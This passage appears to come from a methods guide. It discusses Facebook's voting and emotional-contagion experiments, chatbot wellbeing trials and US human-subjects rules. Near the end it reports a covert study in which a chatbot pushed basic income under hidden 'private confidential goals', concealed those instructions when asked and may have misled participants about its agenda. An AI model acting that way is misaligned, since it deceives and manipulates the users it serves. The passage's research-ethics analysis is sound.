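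For a chatbot developer, the sample size in the formula is the number of people whose outcomes the developer will measure. If a test includes a million users and 1% respond, the sample size is 10,000.

### When the treatment spreads to friends

Spillover is a treatment's effect on people who did not receive it. It accounts for 280,000 of the 340,000 votes credited to Facebook in 2010, so most of that total depends on how well the researchers measured spillover.

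Facebook users had 149 friends on average, many of whom they barely knew. Bond and colleagues ranked friendships by how often the two people interacted on the site and counted the most active ones as close, using a cut-off they call arbitrary, which gave each person about 10 close friends. They then compared people whose close friend got the message with faces against people whose close friend got no message. Because chance decided which message the friend got, the tendency of friends to resemble each other can't explain a difference between the groups. For each close friend who got the message, a person was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. More distant friends made no detectable difference, and James Fowler, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that only the closest 10 friends mattered.

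An ordinary standard error would be misleading for this comparison because it is calculated as if each person were independent evidence. In a network, one user may be the friend of dozens of others in the data, and friends often vote alike. The researchers instead used a permutation test. They kept the friendships and votes as they were, randomly reassigned the messages on a computer, and measured the apparent effect. Repeating this many times shows how large a gap chance alone will produce. In 95% of the reshuffles, the gap was between −0.181 and 0.174 points, and the real figure of 0.224 was outside that range. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2012) describes how the team also generated artificial networks resembling the real one to check that the method could detect a true effect.

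The real estimate was not far outside the range of the reshuffled ones. If chance affected it about as much as it affected them, the true number of indirect votes, estimated at 280,000, could be anywhere from roughly 60,000 to 500,000.

In 2012 the researchers used a stricter definition of a close friend, which left about five per person. Each close friend assigned to the banner raised a person's chance of voting by 0.10 points. When the researchers reshuffled the assignments 1,000 times, 99% of the estimates fell between −0.09 and 0.07. Jones and colleagues explain in the supplement that they had refined this test by redrawing only the assignments of users without a voting record, so that the message's direct effect on a voter could not be mistaken for an effect of the voter's friends. The stories in the News Feed produced no detectable spillover. Multiplying five friends by 0.10 points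 and dividing by the direct effect of 0.24 gives about two extra voters for every one the message mobilized directly, compared with more than four in 2010.

Both experiments therefore suggest that close friends influenced each other, but neither shows how. Bond and colleagues think some of the influence may have come from ordinary conversation between people who saw each other on election day.

A chatbot's arguments would also spread through conversation. Someone who has heard a good case for a basic income may repeat it to her husband over dinner. The researchers will miss the effect on him if he is not in the study. If he is in the control group, they may also underestimate the effect on her. Suppose the chatbot moves its users by 0.10 SD and members of the control group pick up 0.03 SD from the users they know. The measured gap between the groups will be only 0.07 SD.

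This was probably a minor problem for Velez and colleagues' comparison, because they enrolled so few of the voters they emailed that hardly any participants can have known each other. For the same reason, the study could not detect any effect on participants' families. A test inside one company or small town would have more trouble with its comparison, because many participants would know each other.

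The usual solution is to assign whole households or workplaces to the same version. This requires a larger sample, because members of a household are alike and each additional member adds less information than the first. The sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of people in each cluster and r is the correlation between their outcomes. For two-person households with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1.5, and the 525,000 people per group become almost 790,000. Chatbot companies seldom have a map of their users' friendships, as Facebook did, but a researcher could measure the spillover itself by recruiting couples, giving the chatbot to one partner and surveying the other.

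These experiments also don't justify multiplying a chatbot's effect by two or four. Facebook's message displayed friends' faces and asked users to announce that they had voted, whereas a conversation with a chatbot is private unless the user tells others about it. No one has measured how often users do.

### Reminding only one side

If a message raises turnout, a platform could show it only to one side's supporters. Jonathan Zittrain, a legal scholar, made this argument in a 2014 New Republic article, *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*. He imagined Mark Zuckerberg favouring a candidate, using people's "likes" to predict their politics, and hiding the voting reminder from everyone likely to vote the other way. Zittrain called this digital gerrymandering. Everything in the reminder would be true, and the people it was hidden from, who would have the most reason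 to complain, would not know it existed.

At the 2012 estimate of 0.24 points, a platform that reminded two million supporters of one candidate to vote would produce 4,800 extra votes. In a state where six million people vote, that is 0.08% of the total. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so the reminder could have reversed that result, but it could not reverse a lead of half a percentage point. Spillover to close friends would add votes, though some would go to the other candidate because friends do not always agree.

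Facebook denied doing this. Its spokesman told Mother Jones that it had always run these tests "in a neutral manner" and that it had distributed the 2012 button at random. The 2012 supplement supports him, because it includes the script that assigned users to treatments, which doesn't use anyone's politics, age or location. In a 2016 statement quoted by Gizmodo, the company said that it had not used and would not use its products "in a way that attempts to influence how people vote". Read literally, that promise doesn't cover Zittrain's case, in which the platform changes who votes without changing their preferences.

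Random distribution isn't politically neutral either. Sifry pointed out that Facebook's users were disproportionately young, female and urban, so a reminder to all of them probably brought out more Obama voters than Romney voters. Smaller technical choices can also favor one side. Hannes Grassegger, in *Facebook's Voter Button decided an election* (2018), quotes a former Facebook project manager who had heard that developers worried about showing the button on iPhones, whose owners tended to be more urban and liberal.

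Others doubt that online mobilization is strong enough to matter. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied a real $8.9 million advertising campaign against Donald Trump in five battleground states in 2020. Over eight months, the treated group was shown an average of 754 ads per person. The campaign had no detectable effect on overall turnout. It raised turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among people who leaned towards Trump. The interval for the 0.7-point difference runs from zero to 1.4, and the researchers had to sort people by a predicted score because party registration was missing for 72% of them.

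*Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) also describes earlier research on social media ads and turnout as mostly null. Another experiment removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds before the 2020 election and found no detectable effect on turnout, according to a Cato Institute summary. Katherine Haenschen, a researcher quoted in Fortune's *How Facebook Is Trying to Demonstrate Neutrality During the Presidential Election* (2016), said that getting people out to vote could swing a national election, but she later published one of the null results.

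These findings make a secretly engineered landslide implausible, but they concern ads that a campaign bought. Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* that a platform's own messages differ because a rival campaign can answer an ad but cannot put its own message at the top of everyone's feed. A platform can also add a reminder for almost nothing, while the anti-Trump campaign paid $4.46 for each voter in its audience, according to *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*.

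Epstein and colleagues tested reminders on an imitation of Facebook with 534 paid participants. Those who saw three reminders about a special election became more likely to say they would vote in it. This is weak evidence about real elections because the participants had been told to read a feed full of posts about special elections and reported only whether they intended to vote. The researchers used an imitation because they had no access to the real platform. As far as they know, nobody independent of Facebook has repeated the 2010 and 2012 experiments.

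Lack of access also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a platform is acting fairly. During Iceland's parliamentary election in October 2017, the director of the country's media commission noticed that her husband had a voting button on Facebook and she did not. Facebook told Grassegger that notification settings and old versions of the app explained such differences, but it would not tell him who had seen the button or which countries it had been used in. The title of his article says that the button decided an election, but he concedes in the text that nobody outside the company can tell whether it did.

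Zittrain opposed a new law on free-speech grounds and proposed that companies volunteer to become "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of a doctor or lawyer. They would promise not to personalize feeds to suit their own politics and might keep automatic records of how they use personal data. For a voting reminder, the useful records would be the script that assigned people to groups and a count of the people who saw the message. Facebook's researchers published the 2012 script more than four years after the election.

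## Choosing what to measure: the Facebook emotional contagion study

Researchers could check the results of Facebook's voting experiments against public records of who voted, but no such records exist for feelings. To find out whether a news feed makes people sadder, or whether a chatbot makes them less lonely, researchers can use either behavioural traces or self-reports. Behavioural traces include the words people type and the minutes they spend on a service. Self-reports are people's answers to questions about how they feel. Facebook's study of emotional contagion, the passing of an emotion from one person to another, used only traces, and most of the scientific dispute about the study concerns that choice.

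### How Facebook changed the feeds

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes two parallel experiments that Facebook ran from 11 to 18 January 2012 on 689,003 people who used the site in English. One experiment hid some posts by users' friends that contained positive words, and the other hid some that contained negative words. Each time a user loaded the News Feed, every post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user's ID number. A hidden post could appear the next time the user loaded the feed, and it stayed on the friend's own page.

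Facebook sorted the posts with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that checks each word of a text against lists of positive and negative words. One matching word was enough to classify a post, so "Happy birthday" and "I'm not happy about this" both counted as positive. The program counted "happy" but did not account for "not". A post with a word from each list counted as both positive and negative. The method was crude, but it let the researchers run the whole experiment without reading anyone's posts.

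By this rule, 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative. Hiding a tenth of the positive posts removes 4.68% of a feed, while hiding a tenth of the negative ones removes 2.24%. The study therefore needed two control groups, and Facebook hid 4.68% of posts at random from one and 2.24% from the other.

The analysis included only users who posted at least once during the week, about 155,000 in each of the four groups. Nearly 70,000 others posted nothing, so there were no words to count. The results therefore exclude anyone who responded to a gloomier feed by not posting at all that week.

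### What users wrote

Kramer and his co-authors also used LIWC to measure the outcome, the percentage of each user's own words that were positive or negative. The table shows the four results. The last two columns compare the effect printed in the paper with the effect that the paper's test statistics imply.

| Posts hidden | Users' own words | Change (percentage points) | Change in words over the week | Printed effect (SD) | Implied effect (SD) |
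|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.10 | 1 fewer per 5 people | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Positive | Negative | +0.04 | 1 more per 13 people | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Negative | Negative | −0.07 | 1 fewer per 7 people | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Negative | Positive | +0.06 | 1 more per 8 people | 0.008 | 0.008 |

Pew Research Center summed up the study's findings as "not much, actually". The people in the analysis wrote 122 million words, or about 200 each. Hiding positive posts lowered the share of positive words by 0.1 percentage points, which works out to about one fewer positive word for every five people. The effect on a typical user was probably smaller still, because the analysis gave more weight to people who had more posts hidden.

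The 0.02 SD effect is a poor guide to how much anyone's mood changed. If someone posts only ten words in a week, one positive word raises their score from zero to 10%, so scores from short texts vary widely for reasons unrelated to mood. Dividing by that large spread gives a small number, so any effect on feelings could have been larger than 0.02 SD, or there could have been none.

Two of the printed statistics are wrong, including the effect size for the rise in negative words, which is given as 0.001 SDs but should be 0.01. For two groups of equal size, the effect in SDs is 2t ÷ √N, where t is the effect divided by its standard error and N is the total number of people. Here t is 2.71 and N is about 310,000, which gives 0.01. The same formula reproduces the other three printed effects. The researchers repeated the figure that was ten times too small in their discussion, where they argued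 that even an effect that small would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

The other error makes a result look stronger than it is. For the rise in positive words, the paper gives P < 0.003, where P is the probability of a gap at least this large if the treatment did nothing, but a t of 2.19 gives a P of about 0.03. That meets the usual standard of 0.05. It does not meet the standard of 0.0125 set by a common correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests the researchers ran, in this case four.

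Users who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words than their control group, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. If the first figure is right, it means six or seven fewer words per person, a far bigger change than a fifth of a positive word. But the test results don't fit these percentages, because the 3.3% drop has a weaker result (z = −4.78) than the 0.3% drop (z = −7.22) even though the groups were about the same size. It is therefore hard to know how far to trust either percentage.

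### Did the feed change how people felt?

Kramer and his co-authors concluded that emotions had spread through the network, "leading people to experience the same emotions without their awareness". They had not asked the users what they experienced or noticed, so the conclusion depends on the assumption that people's words changed because their feelings changed.

The researchers argued that people weren't simply copying the language around them, because hiding positive posts led users to write fewer positive words and also more negative ones. Someone who only repeated her friends' words would have no reason to write more negative words after seeing fewer positive ones. The researchers also considered whether users were reacting to friends' news instead of friends' emotions. Bad news usually gets a stronger reaction than good news, yet hiding positive posts and hiding negative posts had effects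 of about the same size.

In *Emotion in Social Media*, a 2017 Berkeley doctoral dissertation, Galen Panger found a flaw in the argument about copying. Hiding positive posts leaves a feed with a higher proportion of negative ones. If 46.8% of posts are positive, 22.4% negative and the rest neutral, hiding half of the positive posts raises the negative share to 29%. A user who copies the general tone of that feed will write fewer positive words and more negative ones, as the researchers observed. Posts that count as both positive and negative complicate the calculation, and Kramer told Panger by email that he did not know how many there were. The argument about copying also relies on the increases in opposite-emotion words, one of which is the result with the misprinted P value.

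People may also adjust what they post out of tact. *In defense of Facebook*, by the psychologist Tal Yarkoni (2014), gives the example of a user who logs in to write about a great day at the beach and sees that an acquaintance's father has just died. He may decide not to post, without feeling any sadder himself. Yarkoni thought adjustments like this probably explained much of the result, and the effect was so small that it would not take many of them to produce it. He still defended the study, and thought the public anger was misplaced and would only teach companies to keep their experiments secret.

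People's posts can even become more positive when they feel worse. In research that Panger reviews, Krasnova and colleagues found that people who felt envious while browsing Facebook were more likely to post flattering updates about themselves. A feed full of friends' holidays could have this effect by making people envious. People may also avoid posting about sadness because such posts get little response. *Once more with feeling* (2016), a study of how Facebook users respond to emotional posts, cites evidence that tweets about lasting loneliness receive fewer replies.

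### What Facebook wanted to know

When the study caused an outcry in June 2014, Kramer explained its purpose in a public Facebook post. *Facebook Tinkers With Users' Emotions in News Feed Experiment, Stirring Outcry* (Goel, 2014) reports that he said the company cared about its emotional impact on users. It wanted to investigate a common worry that seeing friends' happy posts makes people feel negative or left out, and it was also concerned that friends' negativity might drive people away from the site. Kramer apologized for how the paper described the research and for the anxiety it had caused, and conceded that the benefits "may not have justified all of this anxiety". Yarkoni's follow-up post, *In defense of In Defense of Facebook* (2014), took this explanation as a sign that the idea had come from inside Facebook and served the company's own needs.

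Another purpose given in the paper was to test whether emotional posts are more engaging. Each of these questions needs a different measure. The number of words people write is a reasonable measure of engagement, and the number of visits would show whether negativity drives people away. But to learn whether happy posts make people feel left out, researchers have to ask them. As Panger points out, few people who feel inferior to their friends will tell those friends, so the researchers looked for envy in one of the places where it was least likely to show. They nevertheless treated the result as evidence against the worry. The data can't support that conclusion or the opposite claim that Facebook made hundreds of thousands of people sad.

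### Evidence since 2014

Panger tested the word counts against people's own reports of their feelings. For a week, he repeatedly asked 344 Facebook users and 352 Twitter users how they felt, and he had them rate the emotions in their own recent posts. These ratings had a low to moderate correlation with the participants' feelings in daily life, so the posts contained some information about how people felt, but LIWC scores reflected almost none of it. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation between LIWC scores and how positive people felt was 0.09 for Facebook and 0.06 for Twitter, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Half of the Facebook posts had eight words or fewer, and typically only one of those words was on LIWC's emotion lists.

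Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, got a similar result from four studies of young adults. People's reported feelings and the emotion words they used on Facebook did not predict each other. Human judges' ratings of the same posts, however, consistently predicted how people felt. The problem is therefore more with counting words than with using text. It also occurs outside social media. The British Psychological Society describes a study that compared recordings of people's everyday speech with their reported mood and found no link between mood and the number of emotional words.

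With 155,000 people in each group, random errors in the Facebook study's measure average out. But if the treatment changes people's words through tact or imitation, those changes all point the same way, and a larger sample only measures them more precisely. When Kross and colleagues simulated growing numbers of observations, statistically significant links between words and feelings did appear, but in three of the six models the links were in the wrong direction.

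Nobody seems to have repeated the original experiment. *Manipulating emotions for ground truth emotion analysis* (2020) describes it as the only known attempt to change people's mood experimentally and then see how their language changed. *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (2015) reported contagion on Twitter by reconstructing which tweets users had probably seen before they posted. But it did not randomize what users saw, and like the Facebook study, it measured the emotion in their posts rather than what they felt. Panger asked people how they felt and found little sign of contagion. The emotions most overrepresented in posts did not tend to be the ones people felt while browsing.

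### A chatbot trial that asked people

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a trial by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, measured people's feelings by asking about them, with the participants' explicit consent. The researchers had participants talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode with a kind of conversation. The modes were text, a neutral voice and a more expressive "engaging" voice. The conversations were about a topic of the person's choice, a personal topic set each day (such as what they were most grateful for) or an impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

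Every week, participants answered standard questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use that harms the rest of someone's life). The researchers also kept the conversations, which contained more than 300,000 messages.

The differences between the groups were small. Among people who spent the same time with the chatbot, users of the neutral voice finished 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a scale from 1 to 4, or about 0.05 SD based on the spread of loneliness at the start. Users of the engaging voice were 0.11 points less emotionally dependent than text users on a five-point scale, or about 0.15 SD. Both advantages shrank among heavy users. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier, but also slightly less dependent, than people who chose their own topics.

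The pattern was stronger for time spent with the chatbot. People who used it most each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person had started. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes. A bad month might have led someone to talk to the chatbot more, so the trial can't show that the extra time caused the harm.

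The comparison between voice and text has a related weakness. People talked for 4.35 minutes a day by text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one, so the treatment changed how long they talked. Comparing people who talked for equal times therefore has the same flaw as comparing only the Facebook users who logged in on election day, because people who talk for ten minutes by text may differ from those who talk that long by voice. Dropouts could also have distorted the groups. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 were in the final analysis, and the researchers excluded anyone who skipped three days in a row or used the wrong mode.

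On average across all the groups, loneliness fell a little over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because everyone in the trial used a chatbot. Facebook's design was better on this point because its control groups had the same share of posts removed from their feeds during the same week in January. Even a trial that measures the right outcome needs a group without the treatment, so a chatbot company that wants to know whether its product relieves loneliness would have to pay some people not to use it.

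Self-reports have problems too. Fang and colleagues list as a limitation that people don't always answer accurately or truthfully. Their participants also knew they were being studied, which may have changed their answers (a Hawthorne effect). The best argument for using traces is that Facebook's users didn't know about the study, so that knowledge couldn't have affected what they posted.

### When traces and answers disagree

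The OpenAI and MIT trial collected both kinds of evidence, and they would have led a product team to different decisions. Using AI models to classify the chatbot's messages, Fang and colleagues found that 47% were empathetic in text, compared with 43% in the engaging voice and 29% in the neutral one. Text users also revealed more about themselves. A team that judged by the transcripts would have chosen text as the most supportive version, while one that judged by minutes of use would have chosen the engaging voice. On the questionnaires, both voices did better than text at average levels of use, even though the neutral voice had the least empathetic transcripts.

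In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found that questionnaires and counts of personal details in messages gave different results for how much people reveal to a chatbot. They had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long survey about the participant's life, and the control group's had no personal information. All three groups reported equally intimate conversations on the questionnaires, but the number of personal details in people's messages grew faster with the chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Its users averaged 3.34 on this count, against 3.04 in the control group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance.

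Both measures may be right, since a person can mention more facts about her life without feeling that the conversation has become more intimate. The count matters more for privacy, because the company holds those facts whether or not she noticed giving them away. The questionnaire is more useful for studying attachment, and personalization made no detectable difference to its results. People in every group felt closer to the chatbot with each session, by about 0.19 SD a day. This trial had no group without a chatbot either, so part of the rise could come from answering the same questions five days in a row.

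The trial also shows how easily a control group can differ from the treatment groups in unintended ways. After the first session, people whose chatbot had a memory were 0.35 SD less inclined to take its advice than the control group, although the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the instructions caused this, because only the two personalized chatbots had been told how to tailor their replies. Giving all three chatbots the same instructions and varying only the information they had would have avoided this problem.

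Falling activity is also easy to misread. Kramer and his co-authors called the drop in words on Facebook a "withdrawal effect". *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed people who used an AI companion for 14 days. Their opening messages got about 3.4% shorter each day, or more than a third shorter by the end. Yet they came back just as often and rated its help slightly higher in the second week than in the first. They had apparently learned how the companion responded and needed to explain less. Someone who saw only the message lengths would have concluded that these users were losing interest.

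A developer testing whether a warmer chatbot comforts lonely users should therefore survey both the treated and control groups before and after the test, using the same questions about loneliness, dependence on the chatbot and time spent with friends. The developer still needs usage logs, which record who received the treatment and how much of it. If the developer also wants to infer emotions from the conversations, the evidence from Kross and colleagues favours having judges rate whole messages over counting words. An AI model could rate messages at scale, but the developer should first check its ratings against some users' own reports of how they feel.

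The questions also have to reach people who have stopped using the product, or the test will miss them, just as Facebook's test missed users who stopped posting. Panger suggested sending short mood questions to people's phones throughout the day, whether or not they were on Facebook. Many people would ignore the questions, and a test with few replies has the same problem as Messing's election survey. Users would also know from the questions that someone was studying their mood, whereas Facebook's users found out only from the news more than two years later.

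## Working out which research rules apply

US federal research rules did not require Facebook to tell its users about the emotional contagion study before or after it ran. A university team running the same experiment on a federal grant would have needed an ethics board's permission not to tell users. The difference comes from the Common Rule, a federal regulation whose application depends first on who funds or runs a study and only then on how risky the study is.

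US agencies adopted the Common Rule in 1991 and left it almost unchanged until a major revision in 2017. Institutions have had to follow the revised version, usually called the 2018 Common Rule, since January 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, still treats it as the current one. Someone planning a test can work through it as five questions:

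1. Is the test research?
2. Does it involve human subjects?
3. Does the rule cover the institution running it?
4. Is the study exempt?
5. If it is not exempt, can an ethics board waive consent?

### Research on human subjects

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A company that compares two greetings to pick one for its app is trying to learn only about its app, which doesn't fit this definition. If it runs the comparison to find out whether friendly chatbots make lonely people lonelier, it is doing research, even if it calls the work quality assurance. Many tests have both aims. An intention to publish suggests that a test is research, but the definition is based on what the test was designed to find out.

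The rule does not cover journalism and history about particular people, public health surveillance, criminal investigations or national security operations. Few chatbot tests would fall into any of these categories.

A living person is a human subject if a researcher intervenes or interacts with them and studies the resulting information about them, or obtains or uses "identifiable private information" about them, such as a private chat log with a name attached. Removing names can take a study of existing logs outside the rule, but not an experiment, because intervention includes "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes. Hiding posts from someone's feed is such a manipulation, and so is adding a line to the instructions of the chatbot she uses. The users in the emotional contagion study were therefore human subjects, even though no researcher read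 their posts.

For existing logs, the test is whether the researcher can readily work out whose they are. This test is hard to apply to chat logs, because people tell chatbots about their employers, illnesses and relatives, and those details remain after the account name is deleted. According to the Congressional Research Service, some commentators doubt that the current definition of "identifiable" protects privacy now that AI makes it easier to identify people in anonymous data. The rule requires federal agencies to re-examine the definition at least every four years.

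### Who has to follow the rule

The Common Rule applies to research "conducted, supported, or otherwise subject to regulation" by a federal agency that has adopted it. It normally doesn't cover a test that a company pays for itself, however many people the test reaches.

A company may still need approval from an ethics board if it takes a federal grant or works with a university that reviews all of its researchers' studies. If it sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression, separate human subjects regulations from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical products, may also apply. Journals have their own policies too, which became an issue for Facebook's co-authors.

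Universities could once voluntarily put their privately funded research under federal oversight. An institution that receives federal money for research on people must file an assurance, a written promise to follow the federal rule on such research. The form used to let US institutions tick a box to apply the rule to all their non-exempt research, whoever funded it. The Office for Human Research Protections, which enforces the rule within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), could then investigate that research too.

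The Office for Human Research Protections is removing the box. Under the plan in its *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form Supporting Statement*, universities can keep the same standard as an internal policy, but federal officials will no longer oversee research they neither fund nor conduct. The new form also drops the requirement in HHS's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) for the Protection of Human Subjects* that institutions commit to a statement of ethical principles for all their research on people. CITI Program's *OHRP Updates the Federalwide Assurance (FWA)*, an undated notice from a research-ethics training provider, describes the changes as upcoming and warns that some states, such as Virginia, tie their own protections to the box. The university's board may soon be the only body that checks whether a privately funded chatbot study followed the rule.

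### Exemptions and deception

Exempt research has to meet the conditions of its exemption but is free from most of the rest of the rule, including the detailed requirements for consent. The eight exempt categories include research on classroom teaching methods and taste tests of food. A plain survey usually qualifies under a category for tests, interviews and observation of public behaviour. An experiment does not fit that category, which allows interactions but not interventions.

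Most survey experiments on AI persuasion would instead have to qualify as "benign behavioral interventions", a category that the 2018 version introduced. The Code of Federal Regulations sets these conditions:

- The subjects are adults who agree in advance to the intervention and to the collection of information.
- The information comes from their spoken or written responses, or from audio or video recordings.
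- The intervention is brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive, and is unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect.
- The researcher has no reason to think that subjects will find it offensive or embarrassing.
- The data are recorded without identities, or would do subjects no serious damage if they got out, or have passed a limited board review of privacy.

The regulation's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles in a noisy room and dividing a small sum of money with someone else. A ten-minute chat about tax policy with a paid adult seems close enough to these. A follow-up a month later should not rule out the exemption either, since HHS (2017) explains that "brief" refers only to the intervention, not to the data collection.

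Researchers who deceive people about the nature or purposes of the study lose this exemption unless each person agreed to the deception beforehand, after being told that he or she "will be unaware of or misled regarding" those matters. So a researcher can hide what the chatbot is trying to do if participants know something is being hidden and accept it. Telling them only that the study is about "using AI in daily life" would not be enough if the real purpose was to change their politics.

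These conditions exclude most tests on an unsuspecting public. Users who don't know about a test cannot agree to it in advance. A test that counts visits or votes also measures something other than people's responses. And a test on a chatbot with teenage users would need a reliable way to leave them out, since the exemption covers only adults.

HHS says in a statement of its regulatory priorities that it is considering revising the Common Rule to clarify terms and expand exemptions. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, a newsletter article hostile to the plan, quotes HHS as expecting a "more risk-based application" of the requirements and complains that officials want to loosen protections against undue influence. HHS had not published a proposed text by the article's date, 20 September 2026, so it was not yet clear whether any wider exemptions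 would cover covert tests.

### Research without consent

A study that isn't exempt needs approval from an institutional review board, and normally the consent of every participant. A board must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are outside science and one with no other tie to the institution.

HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) lists what researchers must tell people. The consent form must open with a short account of the reasons someone might or might not want to take part. It must state that the study is research and explain its purpose, duration, procedures and foreseeable risks. It must also state that people can refuse, or stop at any time, without losing anything they are otherwise entitled to.

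Facebook's data policy, which Kramer and his co-authors described as informed consent, falls far short of this. Users accepted it when they opened an account, possibly years before anybody had thought of the experiment, so it could not have described the experiment's purpose, its duration or the hiding of posts. Kashmir Hill reported in Forbes in 2014 that the policy did not mention research until May 2012, four months after the study. Better wording would have fixed that omission, but accepting the policy still would not have been consent to a particular experiment.

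A board can waive consent, though, or approve a form that leaves some of the information out. It must find and document that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or alteration;
- they could not practicably use anonymous data instead, if they plan to use identifiable data;
- the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare;
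- subjects will receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet "in daily life" or in routine examinations. Everybody's feed has gloomy weeks, and voters hear one-sided arguments all the time, so a board could reasonably class either experience as part of daily life. But in the emotional contagion study, some users had a 90% chance of losing each positive post whenever they loaded the feed. Since 46.8% of posts counted as positive, that could remove about 42% of what they would have seen. The only selection condition the paper mentions is using Facebook in English, and it mentions no screening for age or depression. The tiny average effect doesn't settle whether the risk was minimal, partly because a board would have had to decide before seeing it and partly because the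 researchers measured people's words and not their distress.

Researchers who want a waiver of consent usually argue that asking for consent would make the study impracticable, because people who know about a test behave differently. This is often true, but Velez and colleagues ran a covert campaign after giving participants a general warning, so a researcher with a similar question now has to explain why such a warning would ruin the study. A somewhat less natural result is a drawback, but it doesn't make the research impracticable.

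A platform can meet the duty to inform people afterwards more easily than almost any other researcher can. Facebook knew which accounts had been in the study and could have put a notice at the top of those users' feeds.

### What the boards decided

The table applies the five questions to three field tests and to a company's test of its own chatbot. The two Facebook experiments took place under the older version of the rule, which had no exemption for benign interventions but allowed review boards to waive consent on similar grounds.

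| Question | Emotional contagion, 2012 | Voting reminders, 2012 | Covert chatbot, 2026 | Company's own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the test is designed to learn |
| Human subjects? | Yes, for Facebook | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is research and changes what users see |
| Covered? | Cornell decided it was outside its programme | San Diego's board reviewed it | Both universities reviewed it, despite private funding | Usually not |
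| Exempt? | Question not reached | Apparently not | Yes | Question not reached |
| Consent? | Facebook relied on its data policy | Not mentioned in the paper | Yes, with the topic concealed | Up to the company |

Cornell's decision is the most disputed entry. The university said in a statement on 30 June 2014 that Hancock had seen only results, not individual, identifiable data, so its board did not consider him directly engaged in research on people.

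Judging by the published paper, this is a fine distinction. Its list of contributions supports Cornell by crediting Kramer alone with performing the experiment and analysing the data, but it credits all three authors with designing the research. A correction reported by Verma adds that Guillory, whose original entry gave only a later employer, was a graduate student at Cornell at the time. So two people at Cornell helped design an experiment on 689,003 people, and the university's review board never considered whether the risk was minimal or whether users should be told afterwards. The rule allows this if designing a study is treated as different from carrying it out. That is not a good way to decide who gets protection, since the users' experience would have been the same if Hancock had accessed the data himself.

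San Diego's board approved a similar experiment with Facebook in the same year. The paper by Jones and colleagues mentions the approval in one sentence and does not mention consent. Individual consent forms were not feasible for 254 million eligible users, so the board presumably waived consent. The case for a waiver was stronger than it would have been for the emotional contagion study, because reminders to vote are ordinary on election day and Facebook showed this one only to adults. The researchers also had a good reason to use identifiable data, because they needed names and birth dates to find people in the voting records. Someone could still object that changing who votes affects people outside the study, including the losing candidate, but the conditions for a waiver refer only to the subjects.

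The review boards at Yale and Columbia deemed the eight-week chatbot experiment exempt. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for the study, so a federal grant did not bring it under the rule. A university may apply its own, wider exemptions to research without federal funding. Velez and colleagues do not name the category the boards applied. If it was the one for benign interventions, the boards had to read two of its conditions generously.

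It is unclear whether the study counts as brief, because each mention of basic income was only a sentence or two long but the campaign lasted eight weeks. It is also debatable whether participants agreed to be misled about the study's purpose when they consented to a study in which they might encounter persuasive information. The persuasive instruction appeared under the heading "Private confidential goals", and in a separate test with simulated exchanges, the main model did not reveal its instructions when asked. A participant who asked the chatbot whether it was pushing an agenda might well have got a misleading answer. A sentence in the consent form such as "we will not tell you everything about the study's purpose until it is over" would have removed most of the doubt about consent, probably without affecting the results much.

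None of this suggests that the study was especially risky. But "exempt" only describes the category a study belongs to. Other researchers shouldn't take the same reassurance from it as they would from a board's reasoned approval of covert persuasion, and they can't assume that a bolder study would also be exempt.

### A company testing its own users

Suppose a chatbot company wants to know whether a more affectionate tone makes people dependent on its product. It plans to use the new tone with 50,000 users for a month without telling them, and to publish what it finds. The test is research, because the company wants to learn something about people and chatbots in general. The users are human subjects, because the company is changing their environment and studying how they react. But if the company has no federal funding and no other tie to a federal agency, the federal rules on human subjects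 research don't apply, so it doesn't need an exemption or a waiver, and no outside board has to review the plan.

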